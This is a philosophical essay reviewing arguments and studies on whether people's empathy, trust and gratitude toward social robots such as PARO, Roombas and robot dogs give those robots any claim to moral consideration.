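Clark and Fischer's evidence is mostly about how people switch between scenes. In one recording, a serving robot called Smooth offered water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One of them raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, although the robot had no arms and no drink. She then talked to her friends in Danish in front of it, which would have been rude in front of a person. People also differ in whether they play along. When a robot greeted them, 97% of participants responded in one study, 78% in another and 40% in a third, in which the robot was a wheelchair. Clark and Fischer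 take this as evidence against the older theory that people respond socially to machines automatically.

Clark and Fischer also discuss a study in which 90 children and teenagers, aged 9 to 15, spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings, but 89% said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer's explanation is that the name is ambiguous, so the children meant the character when they said Robovie had feelings and the machine when they said it could be sold. But pet shops sell animals that have feelings, and a twelve-year-old could easily think of Robovie in the same way. It is more telling that 38% would not say whether Robovie was alive, and some described it as something in between.

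Clark and Fischer apply the same analysis to emotions. In one experiment, 150 women students watched a five-minute clip of the film *Steel Magnolias*, and about a fifth of them cried. They were sad for the bereaved mother in the story, not for the actress Sally Field, whom critics admired for the same scene. Similarly, people who watched a video of someone choking and punching a robot dinosaur said that they pitied it. Clark and Fischer argue that people pity only sentient beings, so this pity must have been for the character the robot depicts. But people can also pity by mistake, as when a fake beggar fools them, so the nature of pity alone cannot show whether the viewers pitied a character or mistook the robot for a sentient being.

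Both accounts hold that people empathize with a character, but they differ on who decides what the character is like. Sweeney thinks it is largely the user, while Clark and Fischer think that people try to work out what the makers intended. On Clark and Fischer's account, a user can therefore get the character wrong. PARO depicts a baby seal that enjoys company, so a patient who thinks that it is plotting against her has misread it. But their account has trouble with the Roomba. In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) reply to critics that a driver who begs his car to start is just treating it as human, because the car does not depict anyone. The same presumably applies to an owner who pities her Roomba, and Sweeney's account explains her pity better.

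### Do people really see a depiction?

Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, point out that Clark and Fischer make both a philosophical claim, that robots are depictions of social agents, and a psychological claim, that people think of them as depictions. Either could be true without the other. For example, a museum visitor who asks a waxwork guard for directions does not realize that the guard is a depiction.

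Only the psychological claim is relevant to whether pity for a robot is a response to fiction. So someone could show that robots are just elaborate puppets and still be wrong about why people pity them.

Eng, Chi and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, reject the psychological claim. They compare robots to the actors in a haunted house. Visitors know before and after the tour that the werewolves aren't real, but this knowledge makes very little difference when one runs at them in a dark corridor. Eng and colleagues think that a robot's physical presence similarly leads people to treat it as a real social agent.

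Eng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to switch off a robotic cat after spending time with it. The experimenters had explained that this would wipe the cat's memories and personality, and the cat pleaded with people not to do it. People bargained with the cat and apologised to it. In another study, people gave in to social pressure from a robot that misjudged the length of a line. Eng and colleagues suggest that nobody behaves like this towards a painting.

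Part of Clark and Fischer's reply is unconvincing. They argue that if people see a robot "as" a real social agent, it must be something that only looks like one, and so a depiction of one. But a walker who sees a stick as a snake is mistaken about the stick, which doesn't depict a snake. People might make the same sort of mistake about robots.

The rest of their reply is better. Immersion in a story produces real emotions and sometimes real behaviour. Clark admits to shouting "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. An apology to a robotic cat could be similar. A child may tell her teddy that she is very sorry but it has to take its medicine, while knowing that it is a toy.

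Behaviour in the moment is therefore weak evidence for either side. Decisions that require people to give something up would be more informative. For example, researchers could offer people who have just apologised to the cat a choice between paying to restore its memory and giving the same money to an animal shelter. People who believe they have harmed somebody should find this choice difficult, while people who were immersed in a story should mostly find it easy. Even so, an easy choice would not rule out that they briefly believed the cat was real.

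### Is it sentimental to love a robot pet?

Critics may call it sentimental to cuddle a robot seal and worry whether it is cold. In the pejorative sense, sentimental people misrepresent the world in order to enjoy certain feelings, as when a man remembers his brutal father as a lovable rogue because it feels good. Robert Sparrow made this charge about robot pets in 2002. He argued that owners benefit much from them only if they systematically delude themselves about the relationship, and that this breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately.

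Rodogno's *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* answers with the paradox of fiction, in which people respond emotionally to characters and events they know are imaginary. This may be puzzling, but a reader who cries over Anna Karenina does not believe that Anna existed. If an owner's affection for a robot pet works the same way, she does not misrepresent anything either, so she is not sentimental. Rodogno then grants for the sake of argument that some sentimentality is involved, considers other reasons it might be bad or vicious, and concludes that they do not apply to robot pets.

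The first part of this answer depends on which solution to the paradox is correct. Radford would say that the owner is inconsistent, even though she has no false belief, and that inconsistency is also a fault. But it would be a small fault, and one that every reader of novels shares. The answer also depends on the owner knowing that her pet is a machine, so it defends the widower, who knows what he has bought, much better than it defends somebody who has been fooled.

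Rodogno still worries that if substitute companions such as robot pets come into wide use, people may lose valuable forms of life that help to define who they are. Someone who looks after a living dog has to get up when it is ill and put up with its moods, and she may think of herself as a person who does this. A robot dog requires neither, and if most people chose one, this way of living with animals could disappear even though no individual owner had made a mistake. This is a reason to be careful about how society uses robot companions, even if every owner has true beliefs and fitting feelings, but it does not suggest that anyone owes the robots anything.

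### From fiction to no moral consideration

Sweeney's moral argument depends on how people treat fictional characters:

1. Empathy with a robot is a response to a fictional character.
2. Empathy with fictional characters gives nobody a reason to protect them.
3. So empathy with a robot gives nobody a reason to protect the robot.

Sweeney supports the second step by observing that films can make whole audiences cry, yet hardly anyone wants a law to stop screenwriters from hurting their characters. *Social Robots* repeats the conclusion, describing attachment to robots as "life-enhancing" but not as something that prompts moral consideration for the fictional entity.

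The lack of a law is weak evidence because such a law would restrict free expression, which is a strong reason against it even if the audience's tears mattered morally. The second step is still true, but for a simpler reason. Fictional characters do not exist, so there is nobody to protect.

Unlike a fictional character, a robot exists. The widower's dog is both a character and a machine, and a kick can reach only the machine. Sweeney's conclusion therefore also needs the premise that nothing in the machine can suffer. Sweeney accepts this, and says that what goes on inside a robot still matters. But then the conclusion depends mostly on this premise, because nobody can hurt a machine that feels nothing, whether or not people see it as a character.

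Sweeney mentions in a footnote that people may also invent motives and emotions that animals don't have. Suppose that a girl imagines her hamster as a brave explorer who misses his homeland. Her sympathy with the explorer is a response to fiction, but people still have a reason to protect the hamster, because it can feel pain. So responding to a fiction about something does not show that it lacks moral standing.

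Fictional dualism does at least explain how people could feel strong empathy with a machine that feels nothing, and this undermines the view that the empathy is evidence of an inner life. If the widower would wince the same way whether or not his dog was in pain, his wince is very little evidence that it is. Sweeney says explicitly that robots might get rights for other reasons, and the argument is fair if read as a claim about this reason alone.

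Sweeney also uses two comparisons that don't match: a child with a teddy to describe how people engage with robots, and an audience at a film to make the moral argument. If a boy starts to cut up his sister's teddy in front of her, a sensible parent would stop him, partly because the bear cost money but also because the sister sees someone she loves being hurt. On this comparison, empathy with a robot does give other people a reason to leave the robot alone, but the duty is indirect because they owe it to the person who feels the empathy.

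The teddy is the better comparison because a robot's owner, like a teddy's, interacts with it and imagines much of its character. Sweeney should therefore conclude only that empathy gives no reason to protect a robot *for its own sake*, not that it gives no reason at all.

### Users who may not be pretending

All of this assumes that people know they are dealing with a character, at least when they stop to think, but some users may not. In a commentary published with Clark and Fischer's article, Nathan Caruana and Emily Cross argue that young children, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities may be especially likely to overestimate how autonomous a robot is. Clark and Fischer report that children do not understand how television represents things until they are about four, and do not distinguish fictional worlds as adults do until they are seven or older. They call it an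 open question what children understand about robots at each age.

This is a serious problem for the account as a description. A patient with dementia who believes that PARO is a living seal has a false belief about the object in her lap and is not responding to a fiction. Rodogno's defence against the charge of sentimentality does not cover her either, although it would be harsh to accuse her of misrepresenting the world in order to enjoy her feelings. Any fault more likely lies with the people who let her believe that PARO is alive.

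The moral conclusion still holds, however. If the patient pities PARO because she thinks it is alive, her pity rests on a mistake and does not make PARO a moral patient. Similarly, a four-year-old who thinks a cartoon rabbit has really died needs comforting, but nobody owes the rabbit anything. Sweeney expects people to be protected by their ability to set the character aside and remember that the machine feels nothing. Someone who cannot do this may be really frightened for PARO when a nurse takes it away to charge, which gives the nurse a reason to be gentle about it.

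It may also be wrong to divide users into those who pretend and those who believe. The children who placed Robovie somewhere between living and not living had grasped that it was an odd case, and they seemed neither to pretend nor to believe. A patient with dementia might believe one evening that the seal is alive and joke about its batteries the next morning.

### Characters that answer back

Unlike Anna Karenina, who cannot notice her readers, a robot turns its head when its owner comes in. Jonas Blatter and Eva Weber-Guskar, in another commentary on Clark and Fischer's article, argue that people's behavior reflects this difference. Emotions usually motivate people to act, but emotions about fiction do so only weakly. People who are afraid during a horror film tense up but stay in their seats. Emotions about robots seem to motivate people more strongly. Blatter and Weber-Guskar cite people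 who refuse to hit a robot, and reports of soldiers who risked their lives to save one.

Clark and Fischer had predicted the opposite. They imagine a woman called Amy who sees a forklift truck hit a man and rushes to help him. If the truck hit Asimo instead, they say, she would take her time and let the owner know about the damage. Blatter and Weber-Guskar object that this is only a guess about what Amy would do. They think she might well feel an urge to help Asimo, although she would probably still call a technician rather than an ambulance.

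They do not reject the depiction account. They suggest that people may separate the machine from the character in their thinking but not in their emotions, especially when the robot is physically present. They also suggest that damage to something shaped like an arm or a face could be upsetting even without a character. The second suggestion would help explain the very fast reactions that are a problem for Sweeney.

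Children often act on their feelings for toys, and will run back into the rain to rescue a teddy bear. So a strong urge to act is compatible with make-believe, provided the make-believe is interactive. The soldiers' behaviour is still worrying. Sweeney says that distress over fiction is less significant, both personally and socially, than distress over real events. But if a soldier risks his life for a bomb-disposal robot, his feeling is very significant, at least for him and his family. This is a good reason to train soldiers not to take that risk, or to make the robots less endearing, but it is not evidence that the robot was worth dying for.

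### Robots that write their own part

A teddy gives its owner only its looks to build a character from, and a Roomba adds only movement. A robot that runs on a language model, a program that generates text, can also hold a conversation. It can tell its owner that it dislikes thunderstorms, and mention this again a week later if the system stores what it has said, so the owner does not have to invent much. In Sweeney's terms, the owner has moved back towards the passive end of the scale, where someone else supplies the character.

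But it is hard to say who created the robot's character. Clark and Fischer hold that people make sense of a depiction by asking what its creators intended, as they do with a work by Michelangelo. The engineers who built the robot never wrote the line about thunderstorms and may not have expected it. John Carroll, who also comments on Clark and Fischer's article, makes a related point about GPT-3, a language model from 2020, when he says he expects challenges from systems whose abilities have only a tenuous causal connection to any human authority. If there is no author whose intentions determine what the character is like, the owner has to judge it by its words and behaviour, more or less as she does with people.

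This is a problem for the idea that the user projects an overlay. The owner can be wrong about this character. If she wrongly imagines that her robot loves storms, it will correct her. She also cannot change the character at will, the way a child can decide that her teddy is no longer cross.

A robot's character can still be fictional even if no single author wrote its lines in advance. In improvised theatre, several people shape each character without a script, and the audience still knows that the characters do not exist. A machine that produces the sentence "I am frightened" may be helping to create a character in much the same way. If the machine feels nothing, there is still no one for its owner to wrong.

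The assumption that there is only a machine under the character is harder to check when the robot talks. The owner of a Roomba can remind herself that it is a vacuum cleaner, and nothing it does will suggest otherwise. A talking robot may tell its owner articulately that it has feelings, or that it has none. Neither answer is good evidence, because a system trained on human writing could produce either one whether or not it had feelings. Fictional dualism does not help her with this, because it takes the assumption for granted.

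### Distress that outlasts the encounter

Sweeney claims that empathy with a damaged robot "does not reasonably" lead to lasting distress, because onlookers can realise that their feelings were grounded in a fiction. The word "reasonably" makes the claim hard to test, since Sweeney could call anyone who is still upset after a month unreasonable. Little evidence supports the claim as a prediction of what people will feel, because the experiments on robot abuse mostly measured reactions during the event or straight afterwards.

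The comparison with fiction does not settle the matter either. Most people get over a sad film by the next day, but some books upset readers for weeks, and knowing that the story is invented does not always help. Unlike a film, a robot also has no ending. The widower sees his robot dog in the hall every morning, and if it has limped since the kick, the limp could remind him of it each time.

Sweeney's prediction is fairly plausible for an onlooker who never sees the robot again, but much less plausible for an owner, whom Sweeney's claim leaves out. If the distress does last, it strengthens the case for stopping people from hurting robots in front of those who care about them. A month of misery is worse for the widower than a wince, but the harm is still to him rather than to the robot.

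## Trust in and gratitude to a robot that helps

People can trust a robot and feel grateful to it without feeling sorry for it. For example, a widower might rely on his robot dog to remind him to take his medicine, and thank it even when it doesn't seem to be suffering. He trusts and thanks it because it helps him, whereas he would feel empathy because of what it seemed to be going through. Trust and gratitude might therefore seem a sounder basis for moral consideration than empathy, because the dog really does remind him even if it has no feelings.

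### How people treat robots that help them

*Sharing a life with Harvey* (de Graaf, Allouch and Klamer, 2015) describes how elderly people got on with a health robot shaped like a large rabbit, which stayed in their homes for three ten-day periods. One woman explained to the rabbit that she would have little time to talk on Saturday because her son was coming. Others missed it when it had gone. Sweeney quotes these participants as evidence that people trust robots, but most of the quotations don't show trust, since people also explain themselves to their cats and miss them without trusting them with anything. Only one of the quoted participants mentioned trust, and said they trusted the robot only when it "believed" them. This could mean that the robot had accepted an answer, or that the participant felt taken seriously.

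In *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 Roomba owners from an online forum. Most described the vacuum cleaner as some kind of companion, such as "a helpful assistant" or a family member, and 18 thought it had intentions, feelings and a character of its own. The owners were delighted with their cleaner floors. They also helped the robot by freeing it from under chairs and cleaning its brushes, and in one family the children began to pick up their toys before bed because the Roomba would be cleaning in the morning. This looks a little like returning a favour, although the machine also needs a clear floor to work. Sung and colleagues deliberately chose enthusiasts, so we can't tell from their figures how common such feelings are.

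Bomb-disposal teams have more to be grateful for, since their robots approach the bomb in their place. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military specialists about the robots they used every day. According to Business Insider's *Some Soldiers Are So Attached To Their Battle Robots They Hold Funerals*, their first reaction to losing a robot was anger about the expensive equipment, but some added "poor little guy" or said that they had held a funeral for it. They also told Carpenter that the risk to a robot did not affect whether they sent it into danger. The University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* reports that Carpenter is less sure and would like the military to look into it.

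Recent field studies in homes are mostly small, and their results vary from person to person. *Living with a robot at home* (2026) describes a Canadian resident who said, when researchers took a robot away, "I have a friend and he left." The resident had enjoyed seeing people through the robot, and may have partly missed their company. Another resident, who had also used it for family visits, did not mind losing it because he could phone his relatives. In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026), five women aged 85 to 90 lived with a small talking robot for a year and a half. They enjoyed talking to it, and four wanted to keep using it, but their scores on standard psychological scales did not consistently improve.

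These studies are unusual in following people at home. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a review of 47 studies, found that most research in which older adults interacted directly with robots took place in laboratories. A volunteer who follows a robot's advice in a laboratory usually risks very little, so it is hard to tell how far she would trust it with something riskier, such as her heart medication.

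There is even less direct evidence of gratitude. People do thank machines. In Das Goetheanum's essay *Thanking AI*, for example, the writer's sister calls out "Thanks, Rosie" when her robot vacuum cleaner chirps from its charging dock. But the essay points out that thanking a cashier for a receipt is mostly habit. The woman in Live Science's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life* who says "Excuse me" to her Roomba is probably being polite out of habit too. The widower means his thanks, which makes his case more interesting, but no study here shows how many people are like him.

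### What trust adds to reliance

Someone who climbs a ladder to clean the gutters relies on it without trusting it, and it would be odd for her to feel betrayed if a rung broke. Sweeney summarises philosophers' different explanations for this. Richard Holton considers readiness to feel betrayed part of trust. Katherine Hawley, who uses the ladder example, connects betrayal with commitment, and a ladder makes no commitment to hold anyone up. Russell Hardin says you trust somebody when you expect them to make your interests part of their own because doing so benefits them. For example, a shopkeeper who wants you to come back next week has such a reason to treat you fairly today.

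A robot dog that feels and wants nothing seems to be in the same position as the ladder. It does not know that the widower is relying on it, and it has no interests that could include his. Commitment is a slightly harder case because a robot, unlike a ladder, can talk. If the dog says "I'll remind you at eight", that sounds like a commitment. But if the reminder never comes, the dog cannot make amends. The manufacturer can apologise, mend the fault or refund the money, so if anyone has made a commitment to the widower, it is the manufacturer.

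*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about AI in general. According to Ryan, people who trust someone are confident that the person will do something, believe the person is competent to do it, and are vulnerable if the person does not. They may also feel betrayed if the person lets them down, and they expect the person to act out of goodwill or because it is right. People can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its errors, but Ryan argues that AI does not meet the requirements about betrayal and motive. Some theorists drop those requirements and treat trust as a calculation about what someone will do, which Ryan considers reliance rather than trust.

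Empirical researchers often define trust differently. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* traces their definition to organisational psychology, where Mayer and colleagues defined trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects competence, integrity and benevolence from them. This definition includes benevolence but does not mention betrayal. A patient who rates a robot as highly competent and predictable could therefore get a high trust score even if she only relies on it. So a survey finding that people trust care robots does not show that they trust them in Holton's sense.

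### Appearing trustworthy

Mark Coeckelbergh thinks these requirements are too strict. In Sweeney's account of Coeckelbergh's 2012 paper *Can we trust robots?*, people trust robots that appear trustworthy, and robots appear trustworthy if they are "good players in the social game", whether or not there is an attitude behind their behaviour. Coeckelbergh accepts that some people will call this deception, but he thinks creating appearances is a normal part of social life and supports trust.

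A robot's appearance often affects how much people trust it. *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics* (2026) reviews a French study in which 30 health workers trusted a robot more when it had a very expressive face. Appearance does not always have this effect. In an American study from the same review, 17 doctors and nurses gave similar trust ratings to advice from a robot and from a computer, although they had a more positive attitude to the robot.

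Jonathan Tallant replies that appearances can produce trust without justifying it. He imagines a five-year-old called Wiley, whose sister tricks him into believing that his blackboard is communicating with him. Wiley trusts the blackboard, and blames and resents it when it lets him down. His trust is a mistake because the blackboard is not an agent, though nobody would criticise a small child for making it. Tallant concludes that people can trust objects but should not.

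Tallant's distinction matters in practice because the signs that make people trust a robot may have nothing to do with how well it works. For example, an expressive face doesn't make a robot better at handing out the right pills. Coeckelbergh could answer that he was only explaining how people come to trust robots. But a patient needs to know whether she should trust a particular robot, and his view would then leave that open.

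*Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) describes the result as "trust without trustworthiness". Users develop something like the trust they have in other people, but the machine lacks the properties to be either trustworthy or untrustworthy. The paper concludes that people should not trust social robots for now, partly because it may be unclear who must put things right when a robot causes harm. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

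### Sweeney's argument about misleading behaviour

Sweeney wants to keep some of Coeckelbergh's view, because people benefit from companion robots only if they engage with them socially. But Sweeney also sees a danger in the way robots win trust, and sets it out as an argument with five premises:

1. People come to trust social robots through social interaction with them.
2. The interaction has this effect because robots mimic behaviour that leads people to trust each other.
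3. In humans, this behaviour is fairly reliable evidence of a cooperative attitude.
4. In robots, it is no evidence of such an attitude.
5. People trust robots because they wrongly assume that it is sufficient evidence of one.

The argument's conclusion is that people are not warranted in trusting social robots. Sweeney accepts the first four premises but rejects the last. Wiley really believes that his blackboard has a mind, but according to Sweeney, most robot owners know on brief reflection that a robot's friendliness is a façade, and they go along with it as part of the fiction.

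One of Sung and colleagues' interviews supports this. A man with several cleaning robots called one crazy and another refined, though he said he knew they ran the same or similar software. He was evidently not inferring their attitudes from how they moved. But he was an enthusiast who knew about firmware. The fifth premise may be true of a patient with dementia who believes that her robot seal loves her, and Sweeney's reply does not help her.

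The reply also does less than it seems to for users who do not make the mistake. Their trust does not rest on a false belief, but they still need a reason to trust the robot. A woman buying a used car may know that the salesman's charm is rehearsed. He has not fooled her, but his charm gives her no reason to buy the car. Likewise, premises 3 and 4 imply that a robot's friendliness is no reason to trust it, whether or not the user realises this.

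Sweeney finds the missing reason to trust the robot in a separate judgement about the product. An owner calls her PARO Snowy, and Snowy makes her laugh and appears to care about her health. She may trust Snowy as long as she can assume that PARO is a reliable product, meaning it does what its makers advertise and does nothing else in secret. If she then reads that PAROs record private conversations and sell them to a marketing company, she should withdraw her trust, even though Snowy is as friendly as before. A friendly human usually has friendly intentions, but a robot's software can change overnight without any change in its manner.

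This is sensible advice, but Sweeney's contrast between behaviour and reliability needs a qualification. The robot dog's reminders are behaviour too, and three hundred punctual ones are good evidence that the next will be punctual. Its *social* behaviour, such as wagging its tail or asking how he slept, gives no such evidence. Even a perfect record of reminders is no evidence about what the dog does with his data, since secretly selling it would not make the reminders late. He needs an independent test or an honest company to find that out.

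### Is this trust or only reliance?

On Sweeney's account, an owner still trusts Snowy, though her trust depends on assuming that the product is reliable. But people look for reliability in a ladder too. Whether her trust is more than reliance depends on whether it would ever be fitting for her to feel betrayed, and by whom.

Suppose the widower's robot dog misses a reminder because its battery has died. He may be cross, but nobody has betrayed him. Now suppose the manufacturer has quietly disabled reminders for anyone without a subscription. He could reasonably feel betrayed by the company, because it promised that the dog would look after his health and knowingly broke that promise. The dog made no promise, so it would not make sense for him to feel betrayed by it.

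The character is not a good target for this feeling either. The Snowy the owner imagines does not know about the recording device in her body. If the owner wants to continue the story after reading the news, it would make more sense to imagine Snowy as another victim. So the owner relies on a machine, pretends to trust a character, and perhaps really trusts a company. The pretence may be valuable, since it makes the robot more comforting to live with, but it is not a further reason to rely on the machine.

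Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, are more willing to call robots trustworthy. They distinguish rational trust, trust based on motives, and the personal or intimate trust that highly dependent people may need from a carer. They argue that social care robots are worthy of rational trust and a thin version of trust based on motives, but cannot have intimate relationships. They therefore propose "sociotechnical trust", or trust in a team of humans and robots.

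Trusting a team that includes a robot works well in a care home. If a robot reminds a patient to take her pills and a nurse checks every evening that they have gone, the patient can trust the arrangement without deciding what the robot is. If both the reminder and the check fail, a person can explain what happened. But being part of a team does not make the robot an object of trust in its own right. Passengers trust an airline and depend on its aeroplanes, though only the people who run and maintain the aeroplanes can betray them. A team can also make it harder to say who is responsible, because the nurse may assume that the robot has done its job and the engineer may assume that the nurse is checking.

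The organisation that deploys a robot also matters for privacy. In *The Social Triad Model*, which adds this "deployer" to the relationship between user and robot, 11 participants imagined robots that could provide care. They liked the idea that a robot would not judge a messy house, and agreed that it would be easier to ask a robot than a person to keep a secret. A robot's lack of any urge to gossip is an advantage, but if a care home's managers can read its recordings, they can find out what residents confide in it.

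The same questions arise for software without a body. In *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision*, Sweeney (2026) applies fictional dualism to chatbots that give psychological support, where a failure could harm users much more than a missed reminder would.

Trust doesn't easily justify moral consideration. People who trust someone expect something from that person, so trust mainly creates duties for the one who is trusted. It can also create duties for the one who trusts, since checking up on an honest friend may be insulting. But a robot without feelings loses nothing when its owner double-checks its reminders, and Sweeney advises owners to do so.

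### Gratitude to and gratitude that

Gratitude looks more promising, because grateful people think they owe their benefactor something. But philosophers distinguish prepositional from propositional gratitude. Prepositional gratitude is directed at a benefactor, as when a man is grateful *to* a stranger who pulled him out of a lake. Propositional gratitude is gladness that something good is the case, as when he is grateful *that* it did not rain on his wedding day.

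According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude*, philosophers increasingly agree that only gratitude to a benefactor is gratitude proper, because being grateful that something is so is more or less the same as being glad or appreciative. Sean McAleer's *Propositional Gratitude* (2012) argues instead that this second kind is the more basic of the two, and that it is morally important because of its connection with humility. This dispute over the word matters little for the question about robots. If the widower is only glad that he took his pill on time, he can be glad whether a dog, an alarm clock or a lucky accident reminded him, and his gladness gives him no duty to any of them.

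A person can be grateful that something happened without being grateful to whoever did it, and vice versa. In Lewis's *Should you be grateful to nature?*, an evil doctor tries to poison a patient but accidentally injects a cure. The patient can be grateful that this happened but has no reason to be grateful to the doctor. *Does Gratitude to R for φ-ing Imply Gratitude that R φ-ed?* (Manela, 2019; φ stands for whatever the benefactor R did) gives the opposite case. Yakov has caught one hand in a factory machine, and his colleague Ruth frees him by putting both her hands in, knowing that she will lose them. Yakov should be deeply grateful to Ruth, but he may well wish that she had not done it.

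A bomb-disposal robot that is blown up in place of a soldier can seem to have made a sacrifice like Ruth's. If the soldier's gratitude were like Yakov's, he would have mixed feelings about the exchange and would hesitate to send the next robot. According to Business Insider, Carpenter's soldiers said they did not hesitate. This is not conclusive, because commanders also send people they care about into danger, but it suggests that the soldiers were glad to be safe and fond of the robot rather than grateful to it for a sacrifice. Gladness and fondness would also be the more accurate response, since a robot that feels nothing has not given anything up.

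### Must a benefactor be an agent?

Most philosophers think that gratitude is fitting only towards an agent, roughly something that can act intentionally. Hunt (2021), in *Gratitude Is Only Fittingly Targeted Towards Agents*, defends this view with a list of eleven features that tend to make gratitude fitting. These include that the beneficiary benefited, that the benefactor intended the benefit for them and acted with goodwill, that the benefit went beyond what they could demand, and that the benefactor gave something up to provide it. None of these is strictly necessary, but when the source of the benefit is not an agent, only the first is literally present, which Hunt thinks is too little to make gratitude fitting overall.

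Hunt allows that fittingness comes in degrees. It is more fitting to be grateful to a blackberry bush that gives you delicious blackberries than to one that gives you only thorns, though it is unfitting overall in both cases. Hunt thinks people may confuse being more fitting with being fitting overall. This could explain why the widower's thanks seem so natural. It is more fitting for him to thank a robot dog that reminds him than a broken one, and it is easy to conclude from this that the dog has earned his thanks.

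McAleer's counterexample is a prospector who says he is grateful to the mountain where he found his gold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manela replies that, on reflection, it might be just as accurate to say the prospector is glad he found gold there. Manela also suggests that the remark may sound plausible because the prospector is implicitly treating the mountain as a person. Both explanations work even better for the widower, whose robot dog is easy to treat as a living thing.

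However, a robot may be closer to an agent than a mountain is, because it registers what is happening and selects a response. Sweeney accepts that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue convincingly that AI can meet the requirements for moral agency in a technical sense. Hunt does not say which disputed cases count as agents. A defender of gratitude to robots could therefore accept the agency requirement and argue that some robots satisfy it.

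Lewis's requirement is stricter and would be harder for a robot to meet. On this view, people owe gratitude only in response to goodwill or care, so a benefactor must be able to treat someone's well-being as a reason to help. Nature is indifferent to people, so they owe it no gratitude, though they can still be grateful *for* it. A care robot is a less clear case. Suppose it decides whether to wake its owner by estimating which choice would be better for his health. His health then affects its choice roughly as a room's temperature affects a thermostat. If that is enough to count as treating his health as a reason, many machines can do so. If treating his health as a reason requires real concern for him, a robot without feelings probably cannot do so, and a robot with real concern would have more of an inner life than the working assumption allows.

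### Bardsley's conditions and the dishwasher

Bardsley (2013), in *Mother Nature and the Mother of All Virtues*, rejects the agency requirement altogether. To defend gratitude towards nature, Bardsley proposes that gratitude to a thing is fitting if the thing is the source of a valuable benefit that the person has not earned, and if the benefit does not result from an accidental or regrettable feature of the thing's character.

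The second condition explains cases that others explain by intention. If you find 20 dollars in the street, you don't feel grateful to the person who dropped them because, Bardsley argues, carelessness with money is nothing to celebrate. But a speaker can be grateful for an audience's good manners even if nobody consciously decided to be polite. Lost walkers are grateful to the rescue dogs that find them, although the dogs are probably trying to please their handlers. Bardsley concludes that gratitude is a response to a benefactor's beneficial character, which need not include any intention to help.

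A care robot easily meets the condition about character. Its reminders are not accidental, because engineers built it to give them, and there is nothing regrettable about that. In this respect it is a better candidate for gratitude than nature, which might count as accidental unless someone designed it.

The widower's reminders are clearly valuable, but the evidence that robots relieve loneliness is mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which a group with a care robot did better on loneliness, isolation and depression than a control group. In another study, of the Hyodol robot, some groups of users had lower scores for loneliness and depression, but the changes were not statistically significant. Gratitude for a robot's company would be appropriate only for users who benefit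 from it.

Whether a benefit is unearned depends on how the person got it. Bardsley says in a note that someone who buys a sweater has not received a gift, although unusual kindness from the salesperson might be one. If the widower paid full price for his robot dog, he has paid for its reminders too. If his daughter gave it to him, he has not earned them. But Bardsley thinks people see something as a gift only when its source had a prior right to it. A hiker who comes across a handy stick in the woods is glad, but would be grateful if another hiker had left it at the trailhead. On this view, the widower could see the reminders as a gift from his daughter, who had a right to the robot before she gave it away, but not as a gift from the robot, which never had a right to anything.

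If we set that last point aside, as Bardsley presumably has to for ecosystems, a dishwasher also meets the two conditions. A couple given one as a wedding present save perhaps half an hour a day, which they have not earned, and washing dishes is what the machine is for. The table shows which conditions some of these cases meet, and whether the source of the benefit can itself fare well or badly.

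| Source of the benefit | Valuable and unearned? | Neither accidental nor regrettable? | Can it fare well or badly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rescue dog that finds a lost walker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger who drops 20 dollars | Yes | No | Yes |
| A robot dog the widower bought | Valuable, but he paid for it | Yes | No, if it feels nothing |
| A robot dog his daughter gave him | Yes | Yes | No, if it feels nothing |
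| A dishwasher that came as a wedding present | Yes | Yes | No |

Bardsley could accept that gratitude to a dishwasher is fitting. Some people do feel fond of an old machine that has never let them down, and Hunt cites another philosopher's example of a trusty old car. But if gratitude fits dishwashers, it can hardly show that robots deserve moral consideration, unless dishwashers deserve it too. Bardsley could instead require a benefactor to respond to the person it helps, as a care robot does and a simple dishwasher does not. But a dishwasher with a sensor could meet that requirement too, by running a longer cycle for dirtier plates. The difference in the last column seems to be the one that matters. The rescue dog is a convincing example of a helper that gratitude fits even though it did not mean to help the walker in particular, but the dog can also be tired, frightened or pleased.

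### Wishing a robot well

The last column matters because of what gratitude involves. Manela holds that people who are grateful to a benefactor remember what it did, want to thank it, are more motivated to help it in future, and care more about how its life goes. If Ruth had helped Yakov and he felt nothing on hearing that she was miserable, he would not be grateful to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this goodwill as a disposition to be pleased when things go well for the benefactor and upset when they go badly. But someone can be grateful that it did not rain without wishing anybody well.

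This goodwill makes sense only if things can go well or badly for the benefactor. If welfare consists of pleasure and pain, nothing can go well or badly for a robot that feels nothing. The widower can charge his robot dog, clean it and keep it out of the rain, but none of this would make it better off. If he wants it to be happy, he is wishing the character well, not the machine that gave him the reminders.

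One reply is that things without feelings can still have interests. Bardsley suggests that particular ecosystems have them, because we can say what makes an ecosystem flourish. He cites the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who thought he could be more certain that his lawn needed water than the Attorney General could be that the United States needed to appeal a court ruling. A robot needs charging in much the same sense, but its needs can easily be read like those of a dishwasher, which needs salt because its owners want clean glasses. Bardsley says the argument has not yet established a duty to protect even nature.

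So the argument from gratitude to moral consideration is close to circular. To show that gratitude to a robot is fitting, a defender of the argument has to show that the robot can fare well or badly. But if it can, that is already a good reason to give it moral consideration, whether or not it has helped anyone.

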